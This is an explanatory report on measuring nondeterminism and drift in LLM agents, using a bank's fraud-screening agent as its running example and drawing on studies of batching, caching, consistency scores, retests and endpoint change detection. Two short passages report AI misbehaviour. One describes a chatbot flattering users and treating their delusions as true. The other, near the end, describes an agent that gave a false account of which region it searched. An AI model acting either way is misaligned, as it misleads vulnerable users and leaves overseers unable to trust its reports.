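The bank may still measure a noise floor above zero after setting the temperature to zero and fixing the seed, a number that makes a program's random draws repeat. As Hydari and Iqbal explain, a seed controls only the sampling, so it doesn't remove the rounding differences described earlier.

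Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* argues that those differences arise mainly because a server divides up the work differently for batches of different sizes. When a batch is large, one processor core can add up all the numbers for one request. When it is small, many cores would sit idle, so the server splits each sum across several cores and then combines their results. The two methods round at different points. If the server processes exactly the same batch of requests twice, the model's calculations normally give exactly the same numbers. The paper therefore considers the usual explanation, that thousands of small processors work at once and finish in an unpredictable order, mostly wrong. The bank can't control how many other customers are using the server, so the result looks random to the bank.

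Thinking Machines Lab gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The texts diverged further at later points where the top tokens were nearly tied, and the most common text appeared only 78 times. When the lab switched to routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

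Those routines are slower. In a speed test with a smaller model, the lab's improved version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. *LLM-42* (2026) objects that this slows every request, including those from users who don't need repeatability. *CoRun* (2026) proposes keeping the fast routines and padding the batches so that each request is always processed in a batch of the same shape. A bank that rents its model through an endpoint can use such methods only if the provider offers them.

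Like batching, caching can make an agent's answers differ between runs. Servers save intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when a later prompt begins the same way. Agents benefit greatly from this because they resend the whole conversation at every step, but reused results can differ slightly from freshly computed ones. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measured the effect on 80 multi-step tasks at temperature zero, sending one request at a time to rule out batching. Across ten set-ups, none of the 800 repeated tasks differed between runs when the server recomputed everything. With caching on, 9% to 78% of tasks differed, depending on the set-up.

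The server's output depended on which requests it had handled earlier, which a user can't see. When the researchers restored the saved results to the same state, the repeats matched exactly, so the server wasn't behaving randomly.

These figures count a task as different if even one word changed, so they are not noise floors for decisions. For example, whether Feynman was born in Queens or New York City would make no difference to a transfer. On school mathematics problems, however, *Same Request, Different Answer* found that caching turned some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right. There was no detectable net change in accuracy, so a test that reported only accuracy would have missed these changes.

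Two runs made one after the other may therefore not show the bank how much the agent varies over a normal day, because they run under similar server load and the second may reuse results saved during the first. If the bank ran all its March repeats at night and all its April repeats at noon, it could mistake a difference in traffic for a change in the agent. It should spread each month's runs over the same hours and shuffle the order of the transfers.

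### What to hold fixed and what to compare

The noise floor also depends on whether the tools are live or frozen (returning stored responses). A comparison run with live tools also picks up changes in the customer data, so the bank shouldn't correct it by subtracting a noise floor measured with frozen tools.

Freezing the tools takes more than replaying saved answers. Khatchadourian points out that an agent may make a query on the second run that it didn't make on the first. Suppose the agent looks up the payee's other incoming payments, which it never did in March, so there is no saved answer to return. The replay software could return an error, but that might change the decision. A dated copy of the whole database would be better, if the bank has one. The bank also has to undo any changes the agent made during one run before starting the next.

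The model's input should be the same, word for word, in every run. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, repeated prompts 20 to 30 times at temperature zero. With gpt-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, the number of distinct texts was 24% of the number of runs when the prompts were identical and 57% when they were lightly reworded. Many of those texts probably meant the same thing, but even a reordered field in a customer profile could add variation that the bank would wrongly attribute to the model.

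Then the bank has to decide how closely to compare the runs. Khatchadourian sets out five levels, shown here with examples from the bank:

| Level | What must match | A difference it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Flag or clear | The agent flagged the transfer once and cleared it once |
| Set of tools | Which tools the agent used | Only one run checked the sanctions list |
| Order of tools | Tool names, order and repeats | One run opened the customer profile twice |
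| Tools and inputs | The order of tools and what the agent asked them | One run looked up a different customer |
| Tools, inputs and results | All of this and what the tools returned | The risk score had changed |

Two runs that used the same tools in the same order must also have used the same set of tools. But even runs with identical tool calls can end in different decisions.

Khatchadourian compared the decisions, sets and orders in 2,957 recorded runs of 12 set-ups, each pairing one model with one task. In seven set-ups, the model handled the invented transaction alerts described earlier. In the other five, it handled invented faults in financial data, such as a negative trade price, and chose whether to fix the record, escalate it to a person or quarantine it. The table gives the percentage of cases on which every run matched.

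| Task and model | Runs per case | Same decision | Same set of tools | Same order of tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Transaction alerts** | | | | |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 8 | 86 | 100 | 92 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3 | 68 | 88 | 66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 68 | 59 | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 82 | 100 | 44 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 3 | 72 | 98 | 44 |
| Granite 3.3 (used no tools) | 8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
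| **Data faults** | | | | |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8 | 94 | 94 | 94 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 8 | 84 | 80 | 74 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3 | 94 | 76 | 70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 84 | 56 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 3 | 64 | 36 | 20 |

Most set-ups covered 50 cases, but Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 44 and Opus covered 25 of the data faults. All the models are more than a year old, so the table is more useful for comparing the levels than for predicting how today's models behave.

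On the data faults, Sonnet repeated its decision on 84% of cases but its order of tools on only 26%. Some variation in tool use may be harmless. On the transaction alerts, Sonnet always used the same set of tools and varied only the order or number of calls. But on the data faults, it used different tools on 44% of cases, so it may have based some decisions on different information. On the alerts, GPT-OSS repeated its order of tools more often (92% of cases) than its decision (86%).

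An agent can reach the same decision in every run but act differently. In all three runs on a record with a negative trade price, Sonnet recorded a decision to quarantine it. In the first run, it read the details of the fault, looked up earlier fixes twice, checked the reference data and called the tool that escalates the record to a person. In the other two, it looked up earlier fixes three times and never called the escalation tool. If the bank's agent did this, it would flag the customer's transfer each time, but an investigator might hear about it only once.

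Even the matching decisions in this case are uncertain, because the program recorded unreadable answers as "quarantine" for a data fault and "investigate" for an alert. Three runs recorded as "quarantine" could therefore be three deliberate decisions, three unreadable answers or a mixture. If the bank's software recorded every unreadable answer as a clearance, the agent would seem more consistent the more often it gave unreadable answers. The bank should record "unreadable" as a separate outcome.

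The settings in the log can also be wrong. Khatchadourian's log listed a temperature of zero for the Claude models, but the program had never sent that setting to Anthropic. The Claude figures were therefore measured at Anthropic's default temperature.

### Why the number of runs matters

The percentages in Khatchadourian's table measure unanimity, the share of cases on which all runs agree. Unanimity falls as the number of runs rises, even if the agent stays the same. With k runs, the probability that they all agree is

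pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ

If an agent has a 90% chance of making its usual decision in each run (p = 0.9), the chance that every run gives that decision is 73% for three runs and about 43% for eight. Sonnet and GPT-OSS each made the same decision in every run on 84% of the data faults, but GPT-OSS was probably more consistent, because it had eight runs per case and Sonnet had three. When three runs split two to one, two of the three possible pairs disagree. So if no case received more than two different decisions, about 11% of all pairs of Sonnet runs disagreed. For GPT-OSS, the figure would be between 4% and 9%, depending on how the eight runs split.

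Measuring the share of pairs of runs that disagree avoids this problem, because the expected share is 2p(1 − p) however many runs there are. More runs only make the estimate more precise.

Rabanser and colleagues use a closely related outcome score, (2p − 1)², where p is now the chance of success. It equals 1 − 2D, where D = 2p(1 − p) is the chance that one of two runs succeeds and the other fails. They give the example of an airline agent that approves the same refund request in three runs out of five. Its score is (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04.

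With few runs, the score makes an inconsistent agent look more consistent than it is. An agent that succeeds half the time should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly, and it would average 0.2 over many tasks. With only two runs per task, it would average 0.5. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the study's latest results, says the score describes the runs the researchers observed and doesn't estimate the agent's underlying rate. The preprint's formula made scores too low instead, because it gave zero to every task on which any run differed, so its scores can't be compared with the current ones.

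Rabanser and colleagues also score how similar the agent's actions were. For the mix of tools, they work out what share of its actions each run spent on each tool, and compare these shares, P and Q, for every pair of runs:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q / M), where M = (P + Q) / 2

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 if both runs used the tools in the same proportions and 1 if they had no tools in common. The score is 1 minus the average divergence. For the order of tools, the distance between two runs is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one run's list of actions into the other's, divided by the length of the longer list. The score is again 1 minus the average distance.

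Sonnet's first two runs on the negative trade price used a similar mix of tools, scoring 0.89, but scored only 0.40 for order. Turning one list of five actions into the other takes three changes, so the order score is 1 − 3/5 = 0.40.

A fourth score covers resources such as time and money. It divides each resource's standard deviation by its mean, averages the results and takes exp(−average). If cost were the only resource measured and its standard deviation were half its mean, the agent would score 0.61.

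The study ran 15 models five times on each of 165 research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench, with the temperature set to zero wherever the model allowed it. In the latest results from Princeton University, the outcome scores range from 0.55 to 0.87. Corrected for the small number of runs, these scores mean that on roughly 8% to 28% of tasks, one of two runs of the same agent succeeded and the other failed. The scores range from 0.77 to 0.90 for the mix of tools and from 0.58 to 0.78 for order, so these agents, like Sonnet, vary the order of their actions more than which actions they choose.

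A high outcome score can mean that an agent fails consistently. The least accurate agent completed only 17% of its tasks but scored 0.80, while the lowest score, 0.55, belongs to an agent that completed about half. Because the formula counts only successes and failures, an agent that gives a different wrong answer every time still scores 1.

The newest models in the study, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were noticeably more accurate than earlier ones but only slightly more reliable overall. The reliability score covers consistency along with other qualities, such as how well a model handles reworded instructions. On GAIA, those two models were no more reliable than their predecessors. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can do a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. A bank therefore can't assume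 that a more capable model will have a lower noise floor, and should measure the noise floor again whenever it changes models.

### Whether self-agreement is a sign of being right

The bank could use repeated runs to find doubtful decisions if an agent is more often right when it agrees with itself. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, tested this by having four models answer 200 questions ten times each at a temperature of 0.7, for a total of 8,000 runs. Each question came with ten paragraphs, and the agent had to use search and reading tools to find and combine facts from two of them.

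Mehta called a model consistent on a question if its ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, and inconsistent if they followed four or more. Depending on the model, accuracy was 82% to 87% on consistent questions and 41% to 65% on inconsistent ones. Part of this gap exists because hard questions produce both errors and disagreement. After Mehta adjusted for difficulty, the link between consistency and accuracy weakened but remained for GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, and disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

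The models' own confidence was a worse guide to which answers were wrong than disagreement between runs. Mehta asked three of the models to rate their confidence after each run. Given one question a model got wrong and one it got right, the ratings would identify the wrong one 48% to 55% of the time, which is hardly better than guessing. Disagreement between runs would identify it 65% to 74% of the time.

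Taking the most common answer from three runs hardly helped, raising accuracy by at most two percentage points. Answering only when all three runs agreed worked much better for three of the models:

| Model | Accuracy of one run | Accuracy when three runs agreed | Share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 87% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82% | 88% | 62% |
| GPT-5 | 80% | 88% | 55% |
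| Gemini 3 Pro | 72% | 73% | 65% |

Agreement is least trustworthy on the hardest questions. Among the questions that the four models together answered correctly less than 40% of the time, Mehta found 61 cases in which a model was consistent on a question. The scoring program marked 52 of these wrong, but about 30% of the 52 differed from the answer key only in wording, such as "Kelly Osbourne" instead of "Kelly Lee Osbourne". The remaining 36 or so were real errors, which is roughly six in ten of the consistent cases. One person judged which errors were real, so the exact share is uncertain.

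Inconsistency is also a better warning of errors in some models than in others. Claude was more consistent than Llama, but 61% of its errors came on questions where it was consistent, compared with 25% of Llama's.

Lowering the temperature can remove the inconsistency that warns of an error without correcting the error. In a small test with 20 questions, Claude averaged 1.7 different sequences of actions per question at a temperature of 0.7 and exactly one at zero, but its accuracy was 85% at both temperatures. A bank that wants to find borderline transfers may therefore do better to test with some randomness, even if it turns randomness off for real decisions.

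The bank could run each transfer through the agent three times and send it to an investigator whenever the runs disagree. This would triple the cost of running the model. The runs would disagree 27% of the time for a transfer that the agent flags with probability 0.9, and 75% of the time for one that it flags with probability 0.5.

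## Giving the same cases again after days, weeks or months

When the bank replays its March transfers in April, it hopes to get the same decisions if nobody has announced a new model or new instructions. Some of the flips it finds will be part of the noise floor, and the rest will come from unannounced changes. Human experts also change their judgements from one month to the next, and a large study of fingerprint examiners measured how often this happens.

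### Fingerprint examiners seven months later

In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues retested 72 examiners about seven months after a first test. Each examiner got 25 pairs of prints from that test, without being told they were repeats. Each pair had a mark like those found at crime scenes and a clean print from a known person. The examiner had to decide whether the two came from the same finger or different fingers, or whether the mark didn't support a conclusion.

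The table covers randomly chosen pairs that the examiner had not got wrong the first time.

| First decision | Truth | Repeated after seven months |
|---|---|---|
| Same finger | Same finger | 89% (236 of 265) |
| Different fingers | Different fingers | 91% (426 of 470) |
| No conclusion | Same finger | 91% (479 of 527) |
| No conclusion | Different fingers | 73% (128 of 175) |

Whether examiners repeated a decision depended more on the difficulty of the comparison than on the type of decision. When they had rated a comparison as easy or medium, they repeated 92% of their "same finger" decisions and 88% of their "different fingers" decisions. When they had rated it as difficult, they repeated 69% and 70%, respectively.

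Most changes were to or from "no conclusion", and they were concentrated in a minority of prints. The examiners had all initially agreed on whether to declare a match for 257 of the 389 pairs that came from the same finger. On the retest, examiners changed that decision on only two of those pairs, compared with 44 of the 132 borderline pairs on which they had initially disagreed.

Wrong decisions were much less stable than right ones. The retest included 226 cases in which an examiner had wrongly ruled out a true match, and the examiner repeated the mistake in only 30% of them. It also included four of the examiners' false matches, and the examiners repeated none of them. A bank could therefore use a retest to find doubtful decisions, although it would miss any mistake that was repeated.

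The most useful result for the bank is that most of the examiners' disagreement with their own earlier judgements appeared within about a week. Before comparing two prints, examiners judged whether the mark was good enough to identify someone. Some marks came up twice during the first test, typically about a week apart, and examiners repeated 92.2% of those judgements. After seven months, they repeated 89.7%. They therefore disagreed with themselves 7.8% of the time after a week, about three quarters of the 10.3% rate after seven months. Without the shorter retest, people could easily have blamed all of the later disagreement on the passing months.

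The examiners also became slightly more willing to call a mark good enough. Of 1,403 judgements, 85 changed in that direction and 59 in the other, so 10.3% changed in total and the net shift was 1.9 percentage points.

These rates aren't a target for the bank's agent, because Ulery and colleagues chose difficult prints and most transfers are presumably easy. But the bank can run a better test. A person will remember a print they saw five minutes ago, so researchers have to wait before showing it again. An agent that keeps no memory of earlier cases can decide the same transfer twice within minutes, and the bank can compare that result with the result of a repeat a month later.

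### Medical questions asked twice

In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) also asked each of three chatbots 150 questions that patients might ask about breathing problems, first between 1 and 5 July 2026 and again between 11 and 15 July. They started a new conversation for every question and kept the wording identical. Doctors then compared the two answers to each question without knowing which chatbot had written them.

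The doctors counted two answers as consistent if a patient would do the same thing after reading either one, even if the wording differed. They also rated how urgently each answer told the patient to seek care, on a five-level scale from calling an ambulance to staying at home. They classed a difference of at least two levels, or a change between emergency care and routine or home care, as a major triage inconsistency.

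| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent advice | 94.0% | 89.3% | 84.7% |
| Meaningfully different advice | 5.3% | 8.7% | 12.0% |
| Contradictory advice | 0.7% | 2.0% | 3.3% |
| Major triage inconsistency | 1.3% | 3.3% | 5.3% |
| Acceptable answers, first round | 88.0% | 81.3% | 74.0% |
| Acceptable answers, second round | 86.7% | 80.0% | 72.0% |

Grok gave materially different advice on 23 of the 150 questions. On eight of them, the urgency changed enough to send a patient to hospital in one week and perhaps not in the other. Someone who looked only at the share of acceptable answers would have missed this, because it fell by only one or two percentage points for each of the three chatbots.

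These figures don't show whether the ten-day gap made any difference. Xiao and colleagues used the public websites, where a company can change the model or its hidden instructions without notice, and they declined to attribute the inconsistencies to chance alone. They asked each question only once per round. If ChatGPT would also have changed its advice on 6% of questions within the same hour, the delay had no effect. Asking each question twice in both rounds would have settled this, but it would have doubled the number of answers from 900 to 1,800.

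When a model answers the same cases twice, its number of correct answers can change only by the difference between the answers that went from wrong to right and those that went from right to wrong, so readers can check the reported results of a retest. In *Temporal Reproducibility of Fracture Interpretation in Forensic Radiography*, Aydogan, Köksal and colleagues (2026) showed 300 X-rays to three models in December 2025 and again a month later. They report that ChatGPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 83.0% to 77.8%, which on 300 images would be a net loss of about 16 correct answers. But they count eight answers that went from right to wrong and four that went from wrong to right, a net loss of only four.

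The figures for the other two models conflict in the same way, and all three models' flip counts would fit about 75 images instead of 300. An accuracy of 77.8% isn't possible on 300 images, since 233 correct answers make 77.7% and 234 make 78.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 32 flips would be 11% of 300 images but 43% of 75, so we can't yet tell from the study how often these models changed their answers.

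### Same name, different model

Comparisons over time began to attract attention in 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou tested the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% (recounted in Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, *GardenBench*, 2026). The comparison showed that an update can make a model worse at a task, but it was not evidence that a model had changed in secret, because these were openly different versions.

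Chen, Zaharia and Zou also asked the same version the same questions again to measure how often its answers differed, and got rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes this as the closest published counterpart to its own test of an unchanged model. Most later retests don't include a baseline of this kind.

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found a much larger change in a system that kept the same name. They studied how ChatGPT responds to people with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. One language model played the user for 20 turns, and another graded every reply for harmful behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help. An earlier project had run the same kind of test in mid-August 2025. Kirgis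 and colleagues compared its results with their own from early October, using the 14 opening prompts that the two tests shared.

In August, the endpoint "gpt-5-chat-latest" showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour. In October, the ratio was roughly reversed. The equivalent endpoint for GPT-4o behaved about the same on both dates. A change in the simulated user or the grading would probably have affected both models, so it is a less likely cause of the reversal.

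Fourteen conversations is a small sample, and without repeated sets on each date, nobody knows how much the totals vary by chance. Still, a reversal this large in one model but not the other seems unlikely to be due to chance. The reversal is good evidence that the model changed, but not that OpenAI hid the change, since "latest" in the name indicates that the model may be replaced. Two test dates also can't show when the change happened.

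### Testing every day

Testing more often can narrow down when a change happened, but only if the tester knows how much the results vary without one. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues run about 100 short tests on many models once a day. Over two weeks in August 2026, the scores moved enough to change the models' ranking, and the top three often swapped places.

Some or all of this may be noise. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of passing each of 20 tests in a set of 100 and always gets the same result on the other 80. Its score will typically move by two or three points from one day to the next although the model hasn't changed. If the leading models are only a few points apart, their ranking will keep changing. With one run a day, nobody can distinguish this noise from a real decline.

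In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave a dated version of GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours from 5 August to 31 October 2025, with the temperature set to 1. The question listed four statements about batteries and light bulbs, and the model earned a quarter of a point for each statement it judged correctly. The 6,930 answers scored 0.63 on average. The scores showed no upward or downward trend, and the weekly averages were nearly flat.

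Each full week's average included 560 answers. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.26, so the standard error of a weekly average was about 0.26 / √560 = 0.011. A lasting drop of 0.05 would have been easy to detect. The dated version was therefore stable on this question for almost three months.

Tschisgale and Wulff nevertheless concluded that performance rises and falls in daily and weekly rhythms. They used Fourier analysis, which splits a series into waves of different lengths and measures the strength of each. Six waves, with lengths from 8.6 hours to 7.3 days, were statistically significant in their test and together accounted for 20% of the variance in the ten-answer averages. They suggest that providers may use cheaper methods when their servers are busy, which could lower the quality of the answers.

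The significance test was too lenient for this conclusion. Tschisgale and Wulff shuffled the series 1,000 times, which destroys any rhythm, and set each frequency's threshold at the level that 5% of the shuffled series exceeded. They tested about 87 frequencies, so in a series with no rhythm, about 87 × 0.05 = 4.4 would pass on average. If the frequencies were independent, six or more would pass about 27% of the time. A stricter test would record the strongest wave in each shuffled series, whatever its frequency, and set a single threshold at the level that only 5% of those waves exceeded.

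The size of the variation also suggests chance. If the model never changed, averages of ten independent answers would have a variance of

0.26² / 10 = 0.0068

The published strengths of the six waves add up to 0.00139. If that is 20.3% of the total variance, the total is 0.0069. Random sampling therefore accounts for nearly all the variation, so a rhythm can explain little of it.

The agent's behavior could still vary slightly over the week, and server load does affect the order in which computers add numbers, so Tschisgale and Wulff's advice to spread tests over a whole week is sensible. If the bank always retests on Monday mornings, it can't tell whether the agent is stable all week or only consistent from one Monday morning to the next.

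### Two runs a day for a month

In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot set-ups to score the long-term effects of 40 US presidential actions from −5 to +5, and also asked them about 15 possible reforms. He repeated the questions every day from 13 September to 12 October 2026. Each day he ran each list twice in a row, in new conversations, to measure that day's noise. Most of these studies lack this design.

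Two scores for the same action on the same day differed on average by 0.27 to 0.39 points for the Claude models and Gemini, and by 0.55 for Mistral. Scores from consecutive days differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20 points.

Vasilyev changed the order of the actions in the prompt each day but used the same order for both runs on a day. He thinks the new order is a likelier cause of that extra difference than one day's drift, because one more day of news could hardly alter a judgement about something a president did years ago. The bank could also mistake an effect of order for drift if it pasted 20 transfers into one prompt and arranged them differently in April. It should either keep the prompt identical on both dates or vary the order within each date as well as between dates.

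After that first jump, the differences grew slowly. Answers 25 days apart differed by 0.06 to 0.14 points more than answers one day apart, except for Mistral's. For most set-ups, waiting almost a month changed a score less than switching to another company's chatbot on the same day.

The slow average growth hid three sudden changes:

- **Claude Sonnet 5.** Vasilyev asked the model each day when its training data ended. On six days it answered August 2026 instead of January. On those days, its comments were 16% longer and it gave a score of zero about twice as often. The company was probably serving a different model or configuration under the same name.
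- **Mistral.** On 27 September, the company moved his account to a new version of its service. The visible signs were small, such as a renamed button. But the model's average confidence in its scores for the presidential actions fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5, and its comments on them became nearly three times as long. The new system was also less noisy, with the average difference between two runs on the same day falling from 0.66 to 0.46.
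- **Claude Opus 5.** On five days between 15 and 21 September, its answers became more neutral. Depending on the setting, it gave a score of zero to 8% or 14% of the actions, compared with 0.2% to 2.5% on other days. It then returned to normal on 22 September, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Vasilyev found no announced change that would explain the episode.

A simple retest would have been misleading during the Opus episode. Testing the model on 14 and 22 September would have shown it to be stable, while someone who tested it on 14 and 16 September would have reported a marked change and might have assumed it was permanent. Vasilyev chose the five unusual days after looking at the data, which makes them look more striking than they would in a planned comparison. To allow for this, he also compared all the days before the release with all the days after it, and most of the differences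 remained statistically significant.

Mistral's change also affects the correction for noise, because a noise figure measured only before 27 September would be too high for the period after that date.

### Reading the flips across several dates

A series of retests gives the bank some of the same information even if it can run the cases only once per date. Suppose the bank replays the 1,000 transfers each month from March to June, using the agent from the earlier example that decides 160 of them as if by tossing a coin. If nothing changes, the decisions from any two months will differ on about 80 transfers, whether the runs are one month apart or three.

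Now suppose the provider replaces the model between April and May, and this reverses 50 decisions that used to be settled. March and April still differ on about 80 transfers, as do May and June. But any month before the replacement differs from any month after it on about 130:

| | April | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| **March** | 80 | 130 | 130 |
| **April** | | 130 | 130 |
| **May** | | | 80 |

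Chance would move each of these counts by about 12 in either direction, so the step would be easy to see. With slow drift, the number of flips would instead rise steadily as the months being compared got further apart.

Runs from neighbouring months serve here as rough repeats, much as the one-week retest did for the fingerprint examiners. This fails if the agent changes every month, because then no two runs come from the same agent. Running the cases twice on each date avoids this problem and also shows whether the agent has become noisier.

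### Watching the model between retests

The bank can't replay 1,000 transfers every hour. It can send the model a tiny question every hour, though, and look for signs that something behind the endpoint has changed. Chauvin and colleagues did this with log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gives to possible next tokens. Their test has five steps:

1. Send the letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, together with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. Services that provide these numbers usually return between 5 and 20.
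2. Repeat the request in each of the two periods, because the numbers vary slightly even when the model stays the same.
3. If a token is missing from one reply's list, give it the lowest value on that list.
4. Average each token's log probability within each period, and call the averages aᵢ and bᵢ. For n tokens, calculate the average gap between the periods, S = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|.
5. Shuffle the replies between the two periods many times and recalculate S each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an S at least as large as the real one.

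If one token's average moved from −0.2 to −0.3 and another's from −2.0 to −1.6, S would be (0.1 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.25. These numbers show much more than the reply does, because the model may return the same token every time while that token's probability falls from 82% to 74%.

In laboratory tests, Chauvin and colleagues made small changes to five open models, such as training them a little further or deleting some of their weights. S was higher for a changed model than for an unchanged one about 91% of the time. The test could often detect a single step of extra training. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices.

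For the 189 live endpoints, the researchers used a much less sensitive rule to avoid false alarms. Every hour, they compared the latest 24 replies with the 24 before them. They reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means a typical token's probability had grown or shrunk by a factor of about 2.7. The 37 suspected changes were therefore large shifts in the model's first token, and many smaller ones could have gone unreported. The researchers watched each endpoint for less than three months on average, so 37 is equivalent to a little under one suspected change per endpoint per year.

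Open models, whose weights anyone can download, accounted for 34 of the 37. Open weights don't guarantee a stable endpoint, because an outside company still decides which copy to serve and how. None of the 19 OpenAI endpoints had suspected changes, including the dated version of GPT-4o that Tschisgale and Wulff tested. This fits with their flat weekly averages. It is only weak evidence about their daily rhythm, because Chauvin and colleagues compared one full day with another each time, and a pattern that repeated every day would mostly cancel out.

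Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on a large marketplace returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a method that needs only the text of the reply. It uses border inputs, prompts for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice.

Ties are useful because a small change can break them. Suppose two tokens have equal scores and an update raises one score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.2%, which would take a huge number of replies to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises from 50% to more than 99.99%, which a few replies would reveal. If one token had been clearly ahead, the model would give the same reply before and after the update at that temperature. The researchers prove that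 as the temperature approaches zero, small changes become ever easier to detect with almost any prompt that produces a tie, and nearly impossible to detect with prompts that don't.

To find border inputs, the researchers send many random one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that get different replies. They then send each chosen prompt 50 times to record its usual mix of replies, and three more times at every later check. Rounding and varying server load produce many exact ties in practice, though in theory they should almost never occur. The researchers found at least one border input on 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched.

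The simplest test would raise an alarm whenever a reply from one period was missing from the other. With three replies, this would often fail. If an unchanged model gives each of two replies half the time, all three will be the same in 25% of checks. The researchers therefore use five prompts and measure how far the mix of replies has moved. For each prompt, let p be a reply's share in the reference period and q its share in the new check. The distance between them is

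TV = ½ Σ |p − q|

If a prompt used to produce two replies equally often and now produces only one of them, the distance is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. In the live trial, the researchers reported a change when the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. They checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found changes in eight of them.

One of these has a documented explanation. Together AI, which hosts open models, recorded in its public changelog that on 29 January it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different, newer one. Two others may be connected with a similar replacement. None of the 37 earlier suspicions was confirmed this well, but the endpoints were all cheap and may not be typical of those a bank would use.

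### From a changed model to a changed decision

Both methods can show that something behind an endpoint has changed, but neither shows that any decision has changed. A new graphics chip could change which of two tied random words the model picks without affecting any transfers. Border inputs are chosen because their outputs change unusually easily, so changes on all five don't show how many decisions on ordinary cases would change.

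The agent's decisions can also change without the monitor raising an alert. The monitor sends its own short prompt, so it would miss a change in the bank's instructions or customer database, or in the software that reads the agent's answers. It may also miss a fault that affects only some requests. Chauvin and colleagues note that in 2025, errors in Anthropic's systems degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone identified them, and that at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A monitor that sends a few requests a day would mostly have reached servers that were working properly.

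The bank could adapt the idea by running a few dozen of its own borderline transfers through the whole agent every day. Decisions on these transfers are the most likely to shift after a small change, and running the whole agent would also help detect changes to the instructions and software. The results would overstate the effect on transfers in general, so the bank should use them only to decide when to replay a representative sample.

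If the old model is gone by the time a monitor raises an alarm, the bank can no longer measure that model's noise. It therefore needs to run its sample at least twice on every scheduled date, including months when nothing seems to have happened.

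## Putting old cases to a new version of the agent

A bank that plans to replace its agent can still run the old version, which it can't do after an unannounced change. Before the switch, it can give the same recorded transfers to both versions and study the decisions that differ. The new version may have a different model, rewritten instructions or just one new part. *RAGFlip* (2026), for example, measures the effect of replacing only the component that searches for documents.

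*Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* (2026) describes a working system that stores what its investment agents saw. After a change to an agent's instructions, a program runs recorded inputs through the old and new instructions with everything else fixed, then lists which shares the agent added, dropped or resized.

For the bank, such a trial has five steps:

1. Draw transfers at random from the decision record, including ones the agent cleared. A sample of customer complaints would consist largely of the old version's mistakes, so almost any new version would look better on it.
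2. Write down which decisions should stay the same and which may change, as Khatchadourian recommends. If the new version applies a new policy, some flips are intended.
3. Run the old version on the sample at least twice, with frozen tool responses.
4. Run the new version the same number of times under the same conditions.
5. Compare the disagreement between the versions with the disagreement within each.

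Comparing the new version with the live decisions from March would take less work, but differences between live operation and the replay could also cause flips.

### What the agent could have known in March

The new version should get the same information the old one had. Suppose the agent flagged a transfer in March, and an investigator later wrote "confirmed fraud" on the payee's profile. If the new version opens the current profile, it will see a finding that the old version didn't have. Other leaks are harder to notice, such as a risk score that the supplier has since recalculated. Today's date in the instructions can also mislead the agent, because an account opened in February will look well established if the case is rerun in October.

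In *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Vispute and Kadam (2026) use "mock replay" to compare models or prompts on real past cases without access to the live systems. The replay depends on an accurate record, and an agent's own account of what it did can be wrong. In one example, an agent reported searching the Montreal region when its request had named Ashburn. They therefore log the traffic between the agent and its tools separately, where the agent can't alter it.

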